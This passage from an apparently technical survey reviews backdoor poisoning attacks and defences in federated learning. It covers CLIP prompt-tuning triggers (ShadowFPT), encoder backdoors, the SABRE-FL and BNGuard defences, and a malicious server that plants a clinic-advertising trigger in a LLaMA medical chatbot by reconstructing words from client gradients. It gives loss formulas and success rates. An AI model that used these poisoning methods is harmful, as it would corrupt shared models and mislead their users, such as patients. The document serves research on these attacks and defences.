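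If no class embedding moves by more than $r$, the target class loses at most $2r$ of its lead over any other class. A trigger that gives the target a lead of 0.10 on an image therefore still works if no class embedding moves by as much as 0.05. An outsider does not know how far the embeddings will move, but a client can compute this from the current global prompt. The bound does not cover visual or joint prompts, which change the image's embedding as well.

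### Earlier attacks on shared encoders

Attackers planted backdoors through shared encoders before they targeted prompt tuning. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that together train an image encoder on unlabelled images. Other people later build classifiers on that encoder. Because there are no labels to change, malicious clients train the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same embedding as a reference image of the target class. A later classifier then tends to put both in the same class. One carefully chosen reference image per target was enough.

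In BAGEL's experiments, three of the ten clients in every round were malicious. The attack success rate was 75 to 96 percent on three later tasks, compared with 11 to 36 percent for an encoder without a backdoor. Unlike in the attacks on prompt tuning, the clients in BAGEL train the encoder, so malicious clients can alter it directly.

The researchers also varied the attacker's training images while the honest clients trained on CIFAR-10. When all the attackers shared the same targets, the success rate on the later CIFAR-10 task was 47 percent with a collection of animal pictures, 52 percent with STL10 and 92 percent with ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with small images. The researchers suggest that ImageNet32 is more likely to contain images similar to the clients'. But it also has about 1.3 million training images, compared with about 105,000 in STL10 and 20,000 in the animal collection.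 STL10 has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but did little better than the animal pictures, so the amount of data may explain more of the difference than its similarity to the clients' images.

The setting in *Let's Focus* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2024) is closer to prompt tuning. The server trains an image network on public data and freezes its feature-extracting layers. The clients then train only the final classification layers. Every client has the public dataset and the server's original model.

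With three malicious clients out of ten, ordinary triggers such as squares succeeded in only 4 to 19 percent of attempts on four datasets, while the new attack succeeded in 72 to 91 percent. The attack finds the region of each image that matters most to the model's decision, then covers it with a pattern designed to affect the model much as real images of the target class do. Its success depended on this placement, since a pattern made the same way but confined to a corner succeeded in only 8 to 32 percent of attempts.

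The number of malicious clients had little effect on the attack's success rate on three of the datasets, and the attack still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time with one malicious client among 100. Arazzi and Nocera consider this a strength of the attack. It may also mean that the trigger works without poisoning, since it hides the original object and replaces it with features of the target class. A test with no malicious clients would have settled this, but they report none. Their public and private data were also two halves of the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would work with public data from another source.

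### How ShadowFPT builds its trigger

ShadowFPT applies a similar idea to prompt tuning. Its trigger is a square patch in the bottom-right corner of the image that covers about 2 percent of the picture at CLIP's usual resolution. Before federated training starts, the attacker optimizes the patch on the frozen CLIP model with two aims.

The first aim is to make triggered images resemble the target class as CLIP's text encoder represents it. If $z_\tau$ is the average embedding of several captions that name the target class, such as "a photo of a dog", the attacker minimizes

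$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}\Bigl[\,1-\cos\bigl(f_I(\varphi(x)),\,z_\tau\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $D_s$ is a set of images used to prepare the trigger. The second aim concerns the intermediate layers of the image encoder. Let $h_l(x)$ be the features at layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ their average over the attacker's own images of the target class. The attacker also minimizes

$$L_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}\Bigl[\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{l\in K}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_l(\varphi(x)),\,\mu_l\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

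over a chosen set of layers $K$, so that triggered images resemble real target-class images throughout the encoder and not only at the end.

The images in $D_s$ need not show the target class, because all the information about the target comes from $z_\tau$ and $\mu_l$. $D_s$ only provides different pictures on which the patch has to work, so unrelated photographs would plausibly work too. DarkFed also used unrelated images, but its fake clients could train on them only after receiving the global model.

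Once federated training begins, the malicious client adapts the patch to each new global prompt. It then trains its own prompt on ordinary images with correct labels and triggered images with the target label. It sends the server only this prompt, not the patch or the triggered images.

### The client's own images or ImageNet photographs

The main experiments had 20 clients, one of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Each client held images of five classes, and no two clients shared a class. The researchers used three datasets: Caltech101 (everyday objects), Oxford Flowers (flower species) and UCF101 (human actions).

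One version of the trigger used only the malicious client's own images for $D_s$, and the other used images from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table compares both with the most successful of eight earlier attacks in each setting. Each figure is the mean across plain averaging and eight defensive rules for combining prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts | Best earlier attack | Trigger from own images | Trigger from ImageNet |
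|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Text | 19.81% | 84.28% | 90.36% |
| | Visual | 37.84% | 92.93% | 94.25% |
| | Joint | 51.39% | 93.19% | 98.03% |
| Oxford Flowers | Text | 38.07% | 96.74% | 98.93% |
| | Visual | 30.22% | 98.37% | 98.94% |
| | Joint | 54.60% | 98.07% | 99.18% |
| UCF101 | Text | 25.06% | 99.81% | 99.98% |
| | Visual | 31.55% | 98.04% | 99.69% |
| | Joint | 22.49% | 99.28% | 99.63% |
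| Average | | 34.56% | 95.63% | 97.67% |

Images of five classes were enough to make a trigger that worked on the classes of the other 19 clients. Replacing them with ImageNet photographs raised the average by another two percentage points, so using public images did not make the trigger less effective.

The experiment does not show that public images are better than private ones, because the ImageNet sample covered 100 classes, compared with five in the client's own data, and may also have contained many more images. A patch that has to work on more varied images is likely to work on new ones. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of images and classes. The paper also reports no repeated runs or error bars, so a gap of two points could be due to chance.

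They also did not vary how similar the public images were to the clients' images. They write that they do not assume any overlap between the ImageNet classes and the target classes, which does not rule it out. ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes, and each had a 10 percent chance of being in the sample. Many everyday objects appear in both ImageNet and Caltech101, so some overlap is likely. But ImageNet has very few flower species and no classes for human actions, and the ImageNet trigger still succeeded in about 99 percent of attempts or more on the flower and human-action datasets. Exact class overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

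The attacker could also learn about the classes from CLIP itself, whose 400 million training images probably included many kinds of flowers and sports. The class name might be much less useful for building a trigger when the class is a rare medical condition that CLIP represents poorly, but none of the three datasets tests this.

In the comparison with earlier attacks, the average of 34.56 percent includes many cases in which a defence worked. Without a defence, the strongest earlier attack, A3FL, succeeded in 60.93 percent of attempts across all datasets and kinds of prompt, and in 96 percent on Caltech101 with joint prompts. ShadowFPT's advantage was largest under the FLAME defence, where its ImageNet version reached 97.92 percent and the best earlier attack reached 13.17 percent.

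Some of the published baselines look unreliable. On Caltech101 with joint prompts, the attacks Bad-PFL and PFedBA have identical success rates under seven of the nine rules, and PFedBA provides the baseline for that setting. None of the eight attacks was specific to prompt tuning, although *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed one that optimizes a trigger and CLIP prompts together, with reported success rates above 90 percent. ShadowFPT clearly outperforms attacks from other settings, but its advantage over attacks made for prompt tuning may be much smaller.

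The effect on clean accuracy is similarly hard to judge, because the researchers use the best earlier attack as the baseline instead of an unpoisoned system. Compared with that baseline, clean accuracy under the ImageNet version was about 1 point lower on Caltech101 and 2 points lower on UCF101 with text prompts, but almost 6 points lower on Oxford Flowers.

### How much of the attack is a backdoor

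A trigger that imitates the target class may fool an unpoisoned model, as Hao and colleagues' class-based triggers did. ShadowFPT partly tests this on Caltech101 with text prompts.

| Version of the attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random trigger | 21.32% |
| Pretrained trigger, no backdoor injection | 49.75% |
| Full attack | 90.36% |

The middle row shows test-time transfer, in which the attacker prepares the patch on CLIP and applies it to images at test time but does not poison the prompts. This accounts for roughly half of the full attack's success rate, and the attacker does not have to join the federation to do it. An outsider would need CLIP, public photographs, the name of the target class and some images of that class.

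The unpoisoned trigger's success rate fell to 25.17 percent with Krum and 31.99 percent with FLTrust. The paper therefore describes it as fragile under defences, but this version has no malicious update for a defence to remove. The rate more likely fell because the aggregation rules produce different global prompts. Krum, for example, selects a single client's prompt, and each client here has trained on only five classes. That prompt may therefore move the class embeddings in unusual ways, which can stop the target class from scoring highest.

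The remaining 41 points come from a stage the researchers call backdoor injection, which combines two changes. The malicious client adapts the patch to the current global prompt and also trains its own prompt to respond to the patch. A client could adapt the patch while sending honest updates, so the researchers would have to test that case to measure how much the poisoned prompts contribute.

Defences that examine prompts may miss this attack. When the researchers plot all prompts along the two directions in which they vary most, the malicious prompt lies close to the honest ones, whereas the prompts of earlier attacks stand out. The plot cannot rule out differences elsewhere, because each prompt has thousands of numbers and two directions capture only a small part of it. However, even if a server rejected every malicious prompt, the attacker would still have a patch that worked about half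 the time on Caltech101.

A second test indicates how much the attacker gains from having images of the target class. The attack succeeded in 66.38 percent of cases on average when only $L_{\text{text}}$ was used to prepare the trigger, and in 59.25 percent when only $L_{\text{layer}}$ was used. $L_{\text{text}}$ requires only the name of the target class, which CLIP's text encoder turns into a direction in which to move the image. The Narcissus attacker needed target-class images to find such a direction. In ShadowFPT, the attack could work without using these images for the trigger, though they raised the success rate by 24 points. The malicious client still trained its prompt on its own real images, so this result does not describe an attacker with no data.

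### What the attacker still has to know

ShadowFPT describes its setting as white-box because the malicious client knows the frozen model. In the NIST taxonomy, the client is gray-box, like other federated clients. The white-box label also obscures how the client gets this knowledge. Most white-box attacks require privileged access to the victim's parameters, but here the developers of the pretrained model have published nearly all of them.

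| Entry in the knowledge profile | What the ShadowFPT client has | What an outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Full description | Usually public |
| Classes | The complete list | Often public, at least the target class |
| Data | Real images of five classes, including the target | Public photographs, possibly including the target class |
| Model | The frozen model and every global prompt | The frozen model |
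| Training method | The clients' procedure | That the system uses prompt tuning |
| Defences | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The outsider therefore mainly lacks the current prompt and real images from the system. It also cannot submit poisoned prompts, but this limits its control rather than its knowledge.

The experiments may also have given the malicious client an unusual advantage. It held images of the target class, and no two clients shared a class, so the honest clients could not train the prompt on correctly labelled images of that class. In a hospital consortium, every member would have normal X-rays, and the honest members' updates might counteract the backdoor more strongly. The experiments did not cover the case where several clients hold the target class.

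### Looking for the trigger in the embeddings

A change in the embedding makes the trigger work, but it may also make the trigger detectable. Khan and colleagues based their defence, SABRE-FL, on this idea. They first prepared clean and triggered images from Caltech101, computed their CLIP embeddings and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. During federated training, each client sends the server its image embeddings along with its prompt. The server applies the detector $D$, which outputs 1 for a suspicious embedding and 0 otherwise, and gives client $k$ the score

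$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} D\bigl(z_j^k\bigr)$$

where $z_j^k$ is the embedding of the client's $j$-th image. It then excludes the $m$ most suspicious clients, where $m$ is the assumed number of attackers.

Khan and colleagues built their own attack to test the defence. A quarter of the clients added learned, nearly invisible noise to some of their images and relabelled those images as the target class. The table gives the attack success rate on five datasets that the researchers had not used to train the detector.

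| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

SABRE-FL did better than FLAME and three simpler defences on every dataset, and clean accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of its level without a defence. A detector trained on flower images instead of Caltech101 also worked on the other datasets. The frozen encoder lets both the attacker and the defender prepare on public images, because it will process the clients' images in the same way.

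The defence was less consistent in harder conditions. With 32 clients, the attack still succeeded in 24.7 percent of cases on the aircraft dataset and 14.1 percent on textures. The defence sometimes failed altogether when Khan and colleagues gave the clients increasingly uneven data. In the table, a smaller $\alpha$ means the clients' class proportions differ more.

| $\alpha$ | Aircraft, no defence | Aircraft, SABRE-FL | Food, no defence | Food, SABRE-FL |
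|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.7% | 0.1% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% | 33.0% | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% | 4.4% | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| 0.3 | 86.7% | 83.9% | 71.6% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.3% | 89.6% | 56.7% | 37.3% |

Khan and colleagues present these tests as further support for the defence, but the aircraft results at the two lowest values contradict that. The way the server ranks clients may be part of the cause. The paper treats its two criteria, the number of flagged embeddings and the average score, as interchangeable, but they agree only when clients have the same number of images. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of an honest client's 1,000 images, that client has 50 flagged embeddings. A malicious client with 60 images, 40 of them poisoned and correctly flagged, has only 40. A server that counts flags would exclude the honest client first, whereas one that compares averages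 would exclude the malicious one.

The defence also requires clients to be honest and to give up some privacy. The server cannot verify that a client computed its embeddings from the images it trained on. Khan and colleagues argue that the frozen encoder limits leakage because it never learns from private images. But since the encoder is public, a server that already has a particular X-ray could compute its embedding and check whether a hospital submitted the same one.

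ShadowFPT cites SABRE-FL and argues that defences of this kind share a fragile assumption, but it does not test SABRE-FL, and nobody else has yet reported doing so. Its results cover defences that compare updates, whereas SABRE-FL examines the representation in which the attack mainly operates.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. ShadowFPT's patch has to move embeddings a long way towards the target class, which could make triggered images easy to detect. However, SABRE-FL's detector learned to recognize faint noise across a whole image, and ShadowFPT makes triggered images resemble real target-class images at several layers. The clients in the ShadowFPT experiments also shared no classes, and SABRE-FL was least reliable when client data differed strongly.

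## How closeness between attacker and client data changes the result

DarkFed's fake clients could carry out the attack using traffic-sign images, and ShadowFPT's trigger worked slightly better with ImageNet photographs than with the client's own images. These results suggest that the attacker's data need not closely resemble the clients' data, but neither experiment measured the resemblance. CollaPois, an attack through compromised clients, lets us compare clients by how similar their data are to the attacker's. A study of malicious servers keeps the clients fixed and changes the source of the attacker's data.

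### Steering the federation towards one backdoored model

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes CollaPois, in which the attacker controls a few compromised clients and pools their real data, called auxiliary data. The attacker adds a trigger to copies of these examples, relabels the copies as the target class and trains a complete backdoored model $X$ on the original and altered examples. Lai and colleagues call the attack black-box in another sense of the term, meaning that the attacker cannot see other clients' updates.

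When the server selects a compromised client, that client does no training. It sends a change that points from the current global model towards $X$:

$$\Delta_c = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $\psi$ is a random factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the server averages $m$ clients with equal weight, $c$ of them compromised, and the honest changes cancel completely. Then

$$w_{t+1} - X = \Bigl(1-\frac{c\,\psi}{m}\Bigr)(w_t - X)$$

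With one compromised client among 50 and $\psi$ close to 1, the global model moves 2 percent closer to $X$. After 100 such rounds, only 13 percent of the original distance remains. (The published update rule subtracts the clients' changes, which would push the model away from $X$. The argument needs a plus sign.)

Honest changes do not cancel completely, but they cancel more when client data differ. If $m$ honest changes all have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs of them is $\rho$, their average has length

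$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

For 50 clients, this is 0.71 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.34 when $\rho = 0.1$. The compromised clients' changes all point towards the same $X$, so they do not weaken each other. In ordinary data poisoning, each malicious client trains on its own data, and malicious updates scatter about as much as honest ones.

Lai and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the minimum number of compromised clients, which falls as the honest updates become more scattered. In their experiments, the attack worked with fewer compromised clients than the formula requires. The formula therefore describes a pessimistic case where the honest updates oppose the attack, rather than a true minimum.

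The experiments used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among 3,400 clients, and a set of tweets divided among 5,600 clients. The model sorts the tweets by sentiment. The attacker controlled at most 1 percent of the clients, and the server selected about 1 percent per round. If the attacker controlled the full 1 percent on FEMNIST, roughly seven rounds in ten would include no compromised client.

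The average attack success rate was only slightly higher when the honest clients' data was most uneven (83.3 percent) than when it was most even (79.9 percent). With MetaFed, a training method that gives each client its own version of the model, the rate tended to fall slightly as the data became more uneven.

### Close and distant clients

The differences between individual clients were much larger. To measure closeness, Lai and colleagues count how many examples of each class a client holds and add up the counts in order. With $N_j$ examples of class $j$, the client's list is

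$$P = (N_1,\; N_1+N_2,\; \ldots,\; N_1+\cdots+N_L)$$

for $L$ classes. They compute the same list for the attacker's auxiliary data and take the cosine between the two. Like the L1 distance that Xiong and colleagues used, this measure covers only class proportions, not the appearance of the inputs.

The researchers then divided the honest clients into four groups by how strongly the attack affected them. The figures below are for FEMNIST.

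| Honest clients | Average closeness to the attacker's data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Least affected 50% | 0.85 | 31.60% |

Clients whose data was closer to the attacker's were more vulnerable. Lai and colleagues explain that these clients' updates point in a direction more similar to the malicious updates, so their models end up nearer to $X$. The pattern was similar but weaker for the tweets.

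This is a correlation, because the researchers sorted the clients by outcome and only afterwards compared their data with the attacker's. The sorting score adds clean accuracy to attack success, so the top group also contains the clients for which the model is most accurate. Each FEMNIST client had about 36 test images on average, so chance alone could shift a client's success rate by around 8 points. Sorting by outcome exaggerates the extremes, but chance cannot explain a gap of 67 points.

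The attack success rate also includes test inputs that already belong to the target class. When data is very uneven, some clients may hold mostly target-class images. If 90 percent of a client's test images belong to the target class, a perfectly accurate model without a backdoor would have an attack success rate of 90 percent on that client. Some of the spread in success rates across clients may therefore reflect how common the target class is at each client.

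Adding up the counts in order also makes the result depend on how the classes are numbered. Suppose the attacker's X-rays contain the consortium's four classes in equal numbers, which gives a list proportional to (1, 2, 3, 4). A hospital with only the first class has the list (1, 1, 1, 1) and a closeness of 0.91. A hospital with only the fourth has (0, 0, 0, 1) and a closeness of 0.73. Both share one class with the attacker, and renumbering the classes would swap their scores. An ordinary cosine between the class proportions would be 0.5 for both. This dependence on numbering makes the reported range of 0.85 to 0.95 hard to interpret.

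A more convincing test would be to compromise different clients and measure the same honest ones again. If closeness causes the vulnerability, the most affected clients should change when the attacker's data changes. If the same clients remain vulnerable, the cause is more likely to be something about them, such as an unusual share of the target class.

### What an average hides

Suppose an attack on the four hospitals succeeds in 95, 60, 30 and 15 percent of attempts. The average is 50 percent, the same as if it succeeded half the time at every hospital. But at the most affected hospital, the attack will almost certainly succeed if somebody adds the trigger to a patient's X-ray, and the average doesn't show this. A defence could lower the average to 30 percent by reducing the rates at the other three hospitals to 15, 5 and 5 percent, without protecting the first.

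The average success rate also depends on how hospitals are weighted. If the four hospitals, from most to least affected, hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the test images, pooling the images gives a success rate of 36.5 percent, whereas weighting the hospitals equally gives 50 percent. Many experiments use one shared test set, so they cannot show how the success rate differs between clients.

In the FEMNIST comparison, the attack's average success rate across all four groups is about 47 percent, but the rate is near 98 percent for one client in a hundred and averages 32 percent for half of them. Lai and colleagues found that average success fell when 0.5 percent of clients were compromised, but the most affected quarter of clients still averaged 86 percent across datasets and training methods. Because that figure covers only the most affected clients, it can overstate the attack's overall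 success, so a reader needs both the average and the spread.

In earlier work, Hao and colleagues found that uneven data raised their attack's success by almost five points. But they averaged over target classes and did not report the spread across clients, so the attack could have become less effective for many clients and much more effective for a few.

### A server that alters the finished model

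*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares data sources directly, but its attacker is the server rather than an outsider. The server chooses the training settings, sees what clients send and distributes the final model. It can also alter that model just before release, when no later updates from honest clients will dilute the change. It does not have the clients' records and knows only their general subject, such as medical questions.

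The attacker wants a medical chatbot to advertise a particular clinic when a patient asks for a suggestion, while still answering the medical question correctly. Its other answers should stay as good as before. This is harder than making a classifier output the same label for every triggered image, because each advertisement has to fit a different question.

Four clients first trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a medical dataset called med01. The server then trained the finished model further on 200 question-answer pairs, a tenth of which contained the trigger and the advertisement. The researchers compared three sources for these pairs:

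- dialogues that another language model wrote after receiving only a general request for medical conversations
- med02, a public medical dataset from a different source
- the clients' own data, which the server would not normally have and which serve as a best case

A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including medical accuracy, missing content and bias. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

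| Source of the server's data | Grade, ordinary questions | ROUGE-L, ordinary questions | Grade, triggered questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 7.69 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Synthetic dialogues | 4.67 | 0.12 | 4.24 | 93% |
| Public medical data | 5.75 | 0.11 | 5.35 | 32% |
| Clients' own data | 7.47 | 0.20 | 6.13 | 95% |

Only the clients' own data both produced frequent advertisements and kept ordinary answers nearly as good as before. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an effective attack needs data from the clients' distribution. Even with such data, triggered answers scored more than a point lower than ordinary ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the graders' criteria penalize advertising as bias, but bias accounts for less than half of it.

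The results with synthetic dialogues complicate the researchers' further claim that similarity, not the amount of poison, "governs attack effectiveness". The synthetic dialogues planted the backdoor almost as reliably as the clients' own data (93 percent against 95, a gap that means little with 100 test questions), but they damaged the quality of the answers. An attacker who only wants the advertisement to appear apparently does not need similar data.

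### Similarity or quality?

All three sources supplied the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the differences. The quality of the examples may explain some of the differences. In the published example of a synthetic dialogue, the ordinary answer is a single sentence listing the symptoms of diabetes. A model that trains on such answers may learn to be brief. The grades fit this explanation, since the grade for missing content fell the most, from 6.77 to 3.15.

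The clients' data have another advantage because the model has just been trained on similar data. Further training on such data changes the model less than training on unfamiliar examples of equal quality. ROUGE-L also favours the clients' data because the reference answers come from the same dataset.

The public data are stronger evidence that a mismatch causes harm. In another experiment, the clients trained on med02 and the server used their data to poison the model. The attack succeeded in 95 percent of cases, and the grade for ordinary answers fell only from 6.99 to 6.59, so med02 can carry the backdoor when it matches the clients' data. However, the evidence covers only one mismatched pair of datasets in one direction, and the two experiments used different test questions.

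Their own attack comes closest to changing similarity alone. The server recovers words from the clients' updates and asks a language model to write new dialogues around them. This is possible because of how a network layer learns. If the vectors $z_t$ represent the words in a batch, the gradient of the layer's weights has the form

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t z_t\,g_t^{\top}$$

where $g_t$ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output for word $t$. Every column of this matrix is a combination of the vectors $z_t$. The server can therefore take each word in the vocabulary, with vector $e_v$, and compute its distance from the space $S$ that the columns span:

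$$d(v) = \|e_v - \text{proj}_S(e_v)\|_2$$

Words at a small distance probably occurred in the client's data. Real updates combine several training steps, and LoRA reveals only part of the gradient, so the server gets an imperfect, unordered list of words.

With these lists, GPT-4.1 wrote dialogues that gave an attack success rate of 95 percent and a grade of 7.41 for ordinary answers on med01. The earlier synthetic dialogues, also written by GPT-4.1, led to a grade of 4.67. As in the comparison of sources, the server reconstructed two examples from each of 100 client updates, about 200 in total, so the most obvious difference is the word lists. But the lists also made the dialogues more varied and perhaps more detailed, and the share of poisoned examples may have been different.

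In a test on another medical dataset, med03, the clients trained with LoRA, and the server reconstructed examples from 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent of their updates.

| Updates used | Attack success rate | Grade, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 6.74 |
| 5% | 90% | 6.44 |
| 10% | 95% | 6.77 |
| 20% | 100% | 6.54 |

Without poisoning, the grade was 6.68. More data made the backdoor more reliable but did not improve ordinary answers, which were already as good as the clean model's. The synthetic dialogues, by contrast, produced a reliable backdoor but poor answers. Attack success and answer quality may depend on different properties of the attacker's data, so a single measure of effectiveness would not capture both.

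An attempt to make the reconstruction less accurate was inconclusive. When clients added noise to their updates, the attack still succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of cases, and the grade for ordinary answers was below 4. But the noise alone reduced the unpoisoned model's grade to about that level, so the low grade is weak evidence of the quality of the reconstructed data.

These results do not carry over directly to an outside data supplier. The model learns from the server's examples last, so no later training repairs the damage that poor answers in them do to its ordinary answers. It learns from a supplier's examples alongside the clients' genuine data, which help preserve its ordinary behaviour. In the instruction-tuning experiments of Zhao, Hu and Liu, clean accuracy fell only slightly as the share of poisoned data grew. A supplier with mediocre public data may therefore damage clean accuracy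 less than a server with the same data, although honest clients also dilute the supplier's backdoor.

Clients can also weaken the server's backdoor by training the model further. After 20 small training steps on a client's clean data, attack success on med01 fell from 95 to 80 percent, and after 100 steps it was 8 percent. Clients that receive the same final model would therefore face very different risks depending on how much further they train it.

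The researchers also tested clients with different data, assigning each of three datasets (med01, med02 and med03) to two clients. The attack succeeded in 100 percent of cases with LLaMA and in 85 to 93 percent with Qwen3-8B. They report only overall rates, so the 85 percent could mean a similar risk for all six clients or a much lower one for the clients with one of the datasets.

### Data from outside the task altogether

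Some backdoors benefit from data that look nothing like the clients' data. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, use unrelated images as the trigger. Their malicious clients label handwritten digits as a CIFAR-10 class and train on them alongside ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At test time, the attacker shows the model a digit instead of adding a pattern to a photograph. These digits are even further from the task than public out-of-distribution data.

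Four of the 20 clients were malicious. With plain averaging, the global model assigned 99.03 percent of new digits to the target class. Its clean accuracy was 91.80 percent, compared with 91.93 percent without an attack. When the researchers removed every malicious update, the model assigned 5.86 percent of digits to the target class, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

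The distance between the attacker's data and the clients' data probably helps the attack here, because honest clients have no digits with other labels that could contradict the poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues contrast their attack with edge-case attacks, which use unusual images that still belong to the task. A model that generalizes well may classify those images correctly despite the poisoning.

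But unrelated data also make the malicious updates easier to recognise. The basic attack rarely got past FLAME or Multi-Krum. Xu and colleagues then made the malicious updates resemble those from honest training, which requires each attacker to have genuine task data. This version usually defeated both defences when 20 clients took part.

With 100 clients, FLAME and Multi-Krum kept attack success at about 10 percent or less when all clients had similar data, but attack success approached 100 percent when the clients' class proportions differed. The attackers' digits were equally unrelated to the task in both cases, so the increase came from differences among the honest clients, which made malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

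The researchers' own defence, BNGuard, instead uses the batch normalization layers found in many image networks to detect the distance between attacker and client data. These layers keep a running mean and variance of the values they receive. The attacker's digit images shift these statistics in the first such layer, so the server can group clients by them and exclude the smaller group. Across three levels of uneven data, BNGuard reduced average attack success to 7.79 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 percent on CIFAR-100. It does not apply to models without these layers, and an attacker with public photographs similar to the clients' images would presumably shift the statistics less.

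### Separating similarity from other differences

In most comparisons of attacker data, similarity changes together with something else.

| Comparison | Attack success rate | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL: animal pictures, STL10, ImageNet32 | 47%, 52%, 92% | Number of images |
| ShadowFPT: client's own images, ImageNet | 95.6%, 97.7% | Number of classes, perhaps number of images |
| Lai and colleagues: least and most affected clients | 31.6%, 98.5% | Model accuracy and perhaps the share of the target class |
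| Zhu and colleagues: synthetic, public and client data | 93%, 32%, 95% | Style and detail of the answers, familiarity to the model |

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) tests the amount of data separately, in *vertical* federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same people or objects. The attacker uses labelled auxiliary examples to learn what each class looks like. Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 450 per class usually helped the attack, but only to a limited extent. The attack puts no trigger in the training data, so this finding may not apply to ordinary backdoors. The study also does not show what happens when the examples come from another source.

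Researchers often assume that the attacker's data is similar to the clients'. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) studies a server that reconstructs private training text. It gives this attacker public data with a distribution similar to that of the clients' data, and describes this as the common setting. It adds that a real attacker may have only general knowledge of the private data, in which case the two distributions may differ.

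An experimenter could separate these factors by replacing the attacker's client examples with public ones in stages. Starting with 1,000 X-rays from one hospital, the experimenter could replace 250, 500, 750 and finally all of them with public X-rays of the same diagnoses, keeping the number of images and the class proportions the same. Radiologists would need to check the labels of both sets by the same criteria, or a difference in labelling could look like an effect of the scanners. The experimenter could then measure attack success separately at each hospital, on both a poisoned and a clean model, to see which patients the change in source affects and how much of the effect comes from poisoning.

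## Which assumptions hold in deployed systems

An attacker's data matter only if the attacker can reach the system. DarkFed's main experiments made a fifth of all clients fake, BAGEL made three of the ten clients in every round malicious, and CollaPois controlled at most 1 percent of clients. Whether such shares are plausible depends on the kind of federation, and researchers have disagreed about them since at least 2019.

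### Phones and institutions

*Cross-device* federations train on phones and other consumer devices, while *cross-silo* federations connect institutions such as hospitals or banks. According to *XFED*, cross-device federations often have millions of clients, of which a small subset trains in each round, while cross-silo federations have tens to hundreds, all of which train in every round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a realistic phone federation at 10 million devices or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round.

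If a share $\epsilon$ of a large population is malicious and the server picks $m$ clients at random, a round contains $\epsilon m$ malicious clients on average, and at least one with probability about $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. The table compares four cases. The phones and the 100 clients hold equal amounts of data, and the hospitals have the weights from the earlier example.

| Federation | Selected per round | Malicious clients | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Weight of one malicious update |
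|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million phones | 1,000 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 million phones | 1,000 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 clients, as in many experiments | 10 | 10 (10%) | 1 | 67% | 10% |
| Four hospitals | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 | 100% | 10–40% |

In the last three cases, one client per round is malicious on average, but its update counts at least a hundred times as much in the two small federations as among the phones. An experiment with 100 clients is therefore weak evidence about phones, even if it selects clients at random. Each phone also takes part in only one of every 10,000 rounds on average, so its owner sees few versions of the global model.

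Most other parts of the threat model follow from who the clients are. The next table describes what to expect in most systems.

| | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Open to anyone with the app, unless the server verifies devices | By agreement between members |
| Fake clients | Possible, but the attacker needs thousands | An invented clinic would have to pass admission |
| Compromised clients | Malware has to reach thousands of phones | One break-in yields a large share |
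| Outside data supplier | Can send messages to some phones | Can reach members that buy or download data |
| Task and classes | Visible in the product, such as a keyboard that suggests words | Often announced to staff, patients or customers |
| Similar public data | Public posts, which may differ from private messages | Good for common material such as chest X-rays, poor for rare conditions |

An attacker can therefore easily learn about the task in both kinds of federation. With phones, the doubtful assumption is that the attacker controls a large enough share of the clients. With institutions, a single compromised member already has a large share, so the doubt is whether the attacker can get in at all.

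### How the dispute over attacker shares began

Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each of whom was a client with about 100 images. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens written by certain people as ones. The handwriting itself was the trigger, so no pattern was added to the images. Unlike in some earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

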